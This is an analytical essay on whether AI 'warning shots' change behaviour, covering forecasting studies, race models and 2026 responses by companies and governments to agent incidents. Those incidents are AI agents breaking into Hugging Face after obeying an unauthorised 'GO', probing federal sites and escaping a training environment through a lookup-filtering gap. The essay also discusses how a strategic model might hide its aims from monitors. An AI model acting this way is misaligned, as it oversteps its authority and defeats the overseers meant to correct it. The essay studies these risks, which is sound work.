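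The objection is correct about how people often use the term, but people can avoid the problem by writing down beforehand which events would change their minds, and by how much. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, do this for *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. They then estimated it again assuming that a particular event happened by 2030, and the researchers calculated from their answers what each estimate would be if the event did not happen.

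| Event by 2030 | Worried group: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Cyberattacks | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Two deadly AI disasters, the second worse (ten-minute forecast) | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
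| The same (one-hour forecast) | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.10% |

These are medians from small groups, so small differences mean little. Even so, the first two rows suggest that early mastery of mathematics and hacking is unlikely to serve as a warning. AI has since solved many new mathematics problems. The typical participant had considered this unlikely by 2030, but had also said it would hardly change their view of the danger.

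The sceptics reacted most to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and to deaths. Rosenberg and colleagues found that theoretical arguments generally did not persuade them, but real demonstrations could. The sceptics' estimates rose about tenfold in two of the rows, though only to around 1%. One sceptic called a 1% risk high, but someone else might find it reassuring.

The worried group gave opposite answers about how a deadly disaster would change their estimate of the risk from AI, depending on how long they had to think. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise the estimate, but it may also provoke people to act, which should lower it. The typical worried participant seems to have given more weight to the evidence when given ten minutes, and more weight to the reaction when given an hour. The wording of the question also differed slightly, so the extra time may not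 explain the whole change.

People can say beforehand what event would change their minds, but it may not happen early enough for them to act. One AI researcher, when asked, named an AI taking control of a data centre, and by then it might be too late to do much.

### Why rivals might speed up

Fear of disaster doesn't necessarily make a company slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts everyone. A warning shot makes the companies expect a worse catastrophe. But each company expects to suffer it whether it leads or follows, so expecting greater harm doesn't change which position it prefers.

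A simplified version shows why. Let W be the value of winning and D the cost of a catastrophe. Let a be the chance that a company's own AI would be safe, and b the chance that its rival's would be. If coming second is worth nothing, then

advantage of leading = aW + (a − b)D

When a equals b, the last term is zero and D has no effect. But most companies probably believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, raising D by 100 raises the advantage of leading by 10. A company that takes the warning seriously would then race harder, because it is more afraid of its rival winning.

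*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a warning helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the rewards, for instance through legal liability. Ordinary harms could therefore still matter. Extinction would harm every company equally, but after a damaging hack, victims can sue a particular developer and customers can leave it. A modest harm with a clear culprit might change a company's behaviour more than a greater fear of extinction would.

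### Who expects warnings to help

The researchers at Redwood Research expect more visible incidents because score-seeking models would do little to avoid getting caught afterwards. In the model of failed attempts, v would be close to 1. They think it reasonably likely that incidents worse than the one at Hugging Face will alert people to the danger before score-seeking models become able to take over.

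Such incidents also give sceptics the demonstrations they have demanded. OpenAI had presumably never rewarded a model for breaking into another company, so the attack suggests that models can invent drastic new methods when their goal seems to require them. But Redwood's researchers worry that if abilities grow fast enough, AI could go from causing embarrassing accidents to an unstoppable takeover within weeks or months, leaving little time to respond. Training that removes only the visible misbehaviour could also stop the warnings while the danger remains.

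*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 essay, is more hopeful about warnings. It says the AI safety community had long feared a sudden jump from harmless to lethal AI, which the author thinks the past year's incidents have disproved. The author now gives a 30% chance that people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over, and is more optimistic about this than a year earlier. The incidents are good evidence that some dangerous behaviour appears before AI is strong enough to take over, but they can't show that every dangerous AI will reveal itself early, because an AI that hid successfully would not be among them.

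Other estimates depend on the size of the event. One forum commenter considered an AI disaster that quickly and visibly killed at least a million people in or near the rich countries, with no doubt about the cause. The commenter gave more than a 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would stop for a month, and more than 50% that it would stop for a year. Another forecaster asked how likely warnings were to turn a future that would otherwise end in catastrophe into a good one, and multiplied four rough guesses:

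- a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens;
- a 50% chance that people concerned about AI risk have a good plan for it;
- a 35% chance that they have enough influence to carry out the plan;
- a 5% chance that the plan is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

The product is about 0.66%. These two people could agree, since a year's pause after a million deaths might still leave the underlying problem unsolved. The second estimate depends mostly on its last factor, which reflects how hard the forecaster thinks it is to make AI safe. Someone who put that factor at 50% would get 6.6%.

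### Whether a long gap is good news

A long gap between technical and strategic mastery gives people more time and more incidents to learn from, but the extra incidents help less if people get used to them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that four serious incidents happen each year, that each has a 10% chance of setting off an adequate response, and that the response takes a year to put into effect. Only incidents at least a year before the end of the gap can help. If people do get used to incidents, suppose that each one after the first is 20% less likely to set off a response than the one before.

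| | Two-year gap | Ten-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that come in time | 4 | 36 |
| Chance of an adequate response without habituation | 34% | 98% |
| Chance of an adequate response with habituation | 26% | 40% |

A long gap almost guarantees a response if people don't get used to the incidents. With habituation, nine times as many incidents raise the chance of a response by only 14 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain comes from the early ones. Habituation isn't inevitable, because an unusually severe incident can renew people's attention. But the essay *Warning Shots* doubts that people can still hear warnings as they once did, partly because political groups get their news from separate feeds. An event that alarms one group may hardly reach another.

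A long gap could also lead people to believe that AI failures are always clumsy, because clumsy attempts are easier to notice. Suppose AI systems make 100 attempts to escape control, 80 of them clumsy and 20 careful. If people notice half of the clumsy attempts and 5% of the careful ones, they will see 40 clumsy attempts and one careful one. Nearly 98% of the known attempts would be clumsy, compared with 80% of all attempts. After ten years of such cases, officials might reasonably but wrongly believe that they would always have warning of trouble.

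The end of the gap would then be especially dangerous. As AI got better at strategy, visible incidents might fall, and companies would probably take credit for making their models safer. But incidents would also fall if models had only become better at hiding their misbehaviour. One way to tell the difference is to secretly stage misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch. If they still catch nearly all the staged cases, including carefully hidden ones, a fall in real incidents is much stronger evidence that models have become safer.

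With a short gap, people would have less time to get used to incidents, and each one would be more sudden and surprising. The AI that failed would also be closer in ability to the one that might succeed, so its failure would teach people more about the real danger. But there might be very few failures. The model of failed attempts reaches 90% by assuming that a poor strategist can keep trying for as long as it takes. If it tried only once before a much better strategist replaced it, the chance of a warning would be slightly less than even.

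A short gap also leaves too little time for ordinary politics. One participant in the EA Forum discussion says activists normally expect a significant law or reform to take six to ten years. If the gap lasts only one or two years, people can act on a warning only if a policy is already drafted and has supporters in government. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, partly because officials had wanted many of its powers for years. Critics still argue about whether the law was wise.

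## How companies and governments responded in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning that did limited damage and had a known culprit. The months since then are the best test so far of whether early harm from hacking changes what people do. Some responses were security measures, meant to strengthen the barriers around agents and the defences of their possible victims. Others aimed to make models behave better or to slow AI development. Security measures are the easiest to agree on, but they offer the least protection against an AI that is good at strategy.

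### OpenAI's pauses

In April, before the July incident, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. This shows that a company may act on a capability before it causes a public accident, but it is not evidence that the July warning worked.

Soon after discovering what its agents had done, OpenAI stopped all runs on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then let projects resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

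OpenAI warned on 7 August that its forthcoming Astra model might soon have "Critical" hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that the company's own framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow down at this point. OpenAI would therefore probably have restricted Astra even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face.

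The company has given mixed accounts of its motives. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later a spokesperson said Astra's release was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", as Fortune (2026) reports.

Comparing each new measure with what went wrong in July gives a better idea of why it was adopted. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which the July tests lacked, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that all this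 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, which suggests that good publicity was not its only motive.

The changes to training also match the July failures. In its August account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described new training exercises. Some reward a model for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and stopping safely. Others teach a model to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the "GO" that persuaded one agent to attack. OpenAI says it was speeding up existing work, so the incident probably changed its priorities more than its plans.

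OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a few weeks late, after first giving access to a small group of organisations that it declined to name. If the delay was three weeks and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay made the time horizon of the best available model about 12% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The hold on the largest training run could matter more, because it delays models that do not exist yet.

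### The September escape

The new barriers soon failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and that OpenAI's kill switch did not work. Within six days, OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models.

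Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after the disclosure that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only with additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

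The escape reflects poorly on OpenAI's security, but the company responded faster than it had earlier in the year. In the earlier case, almost eight weeks passed between staff first noticing agents on the internet and OpenAI beginning to stop the tests. In September, less than a week passed between the escape and a public pause. The two cases differ in other ways, but the faster response is the clearest sign that the July incident changed how the company behaves.

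OpenAI also began to disclose more. By late September it had published six other reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. After July, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins. Investigators can't learn from accidents that companies keep secret, so the practice of disclosing them could last longer than any particular safeguard.

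Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says both companies are releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. It had already admitted to Claude's break-ins, so this assurance is hard to accept without more evidence. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger successor to GPT-6 Astra.

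### Proposals to limit capability

The most ambitious responses concerned the pace of development. Later in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists among the signatories the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The heads of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not signed.

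The letter appeared within about ten days of OpenAI's admission. Collecting more than a thousand signatures usually takes longer, so the campaign had probably begun earlier. But the letter is the best evidence that some people drew from the summer a lesson that went beyond hacking, because it is about AI that does AI research.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, reads the letter as an attempt to solve a coordination problem. Each company fears that if it stops alone, its rivals will build the dangerous systems anyway. If all the companies know that the others would also stop, the US government could solve the American half of the problem by regulation. The Chinese half is harder because it needs a treaty and a way to check for cheating. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, guesses that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10%.

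Four months later, OpenAI's leaders made a more specific proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure of capability. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that laboratories should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

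Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. At 50% the perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity is better. The expression inside the brackets is called the loss.

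On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects to basing a limit on loss. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

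The last objection matters most for the order in which AI gains abilities. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in hacking skill if only one had practised on thousands of exercises. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model by training it on tasks that can be checked automatically. OpenAI blames that kind of training for some of the habits its agents showed in July. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the training that contributed to the accident, and it would allow AI's skills in mathematics and hacking to move further ahead of its skill in strategy.

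Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. They did say the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which at least addresses the danger of a model that hides its aims. But so far the two companies have only exchanged data and essays, and no company has accepted a limit that would make it give up its lead.

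### Washington

In June, President Trump had already signed an executive order that set up a process for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Axios reports that agencies also had until 1 August to establish a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. Both steps were responses to growing capability and aim mainly at security.

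A month with a model before its release would be a large improvement on recent practice. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks and now sometimes get only five days. But examining a model before release does not prevent accidents during development, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

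The summer's incidents did not persuade Trump to slow the industry. Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown, and that he told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The same week, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The incidents may have had little to do with the agreement, since observers had expected talks between the two countries since at least July.

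In July, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that goes further. The FRONTIER Act covers risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #35* calls it a significant improvement on an earlier proposal by the same two members, so their effort also began before the attack. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

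The new Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both houses in November, and according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

### Brussels and London

Of these governments, only the European Union has used legal powers against the companies over the incidents. In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a first test of the EU's AI Act.

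Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $900 million for a company with yearly sales of $30 billion.

The AI Act exempts research, so it may not cover the escapes of both companies' agents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers dispute this (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The outcome matters well beyond hacking because a concealed bid for power would probably begin before a model is released. Regulators will be able to examine what companies do with unreleased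 models if the Act covers that work. Otherwise, they might have no authority over even a much worse accident in testing.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August under a timetable set before the incidents. The incidents gave it a first case and perhaps the confidence to pursue it.

Britain has focused almost entirely on defence. In *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. On 1 December, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardest test network, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing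 security updates within hours.

This advice is sensible, and the agency issued it in response to a test result, before criminals had the same ability. But most of it repeats, with more urgency, what the agency already recommended. An organisation that followed all of it would be harder to hack, but no better prepared for an AI that could deceive its directors.

### Courts, voters and sceptics

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The suit is the most direct attempt to stop development,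 but it could also lead executives to issue fewer warnings if theirs are cited in court.

AI became a prominent subject in the November elections, but hacking did not. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are harms that voters experience directly, unlike the Hugging Face attack. Elections are a crude measure of opinion, though. Pollsters trying to isolate the attack's effect would need to ask the same question before and after July, and would still have to account for other events that summer.

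Altman said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Many experts outside the company were skeptical. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI needs to raise money and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Alexander replies that a company would be unlikely to invent an incident that made it pause its own training. The pauses and the cost of monitoring support Alexander's argument, although an incident can be both real and useful for publicity.

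Others accepted the facts but concluded little from them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the limited damage reassuring, comparing him to a patient who learns that he has cancer and relaxes because the first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison is fair if AI keeps improving and the underlying fault remains, but less fair if companies fix the fault.

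### What the warnings changed

Within about a month in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and OpenAI gave its warning about Astra. So much happened at once that no one can say exactly how much each event influenced the responses. It is easier to say which responses had begun before July, and whether they would help against an AI that hides its aims and waits.

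| Response | Under way before July? | Help against a patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Astra | Yes, the framework required them | Little, beyond containing it |
| US testing before release | Yes | Little, if it behaves well in tests |
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | Partly | Some, while its reasoning is readable |
| Training agents to stop safely | Partly | Uncertain |
| Shared limits on capability | As an idea, without a detailed plan | A good deal, if anyone enforced them |
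| EU investigations | The powers were, the case was not | Some, if they cover internal research |
| British security advice | Mostly | Very little |

Someone who thinks the warnings worked can point to OpenAI, which paused training twice, accepted a large monitoring bill and reacted much faster in September than in spring. More than a thousand people in the industry asked for help in slowing down, and the leaders of two rival companies are now discussing how to measure a limit, which would have seemed unlikely two years earlier. On this view, the response is more impressive because it came after little harm and no deaths.

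Someone who thinks people absorbed the warnings can cite the release dates. A model rated "Critical" came out a few weeks late, and a stronger one followed within three months. Most of the American and European measures rest on decisions made before July. Axios reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs, so it took notice only after a break-in at another company. If another company also waits for an incident like this, its model may be more dangerous.

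The evidence supports the hopeful view of OpenAI's response and the gloomier view of almost everyone else's. The incident changed how OpenAI tests and supervises its agents, and probably made other companies more open about their accidents. It has also made it respectable to discuss limits on the pace of AI, but has not yet led to any limit that binds a company against its interests. Five months is a short time to pass laws, so governments deserve some patience, but AI's hacking ability may have doubled in that time.

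OpenAI's new monitoring is also best suited to agents like the ones it caught, which wrote down their plans and made little effort to hide them from people. A model with better strategic judgement might guess that someone was reading its reasoning, and OpenAI got very little practice at catching such a model from the July incident.
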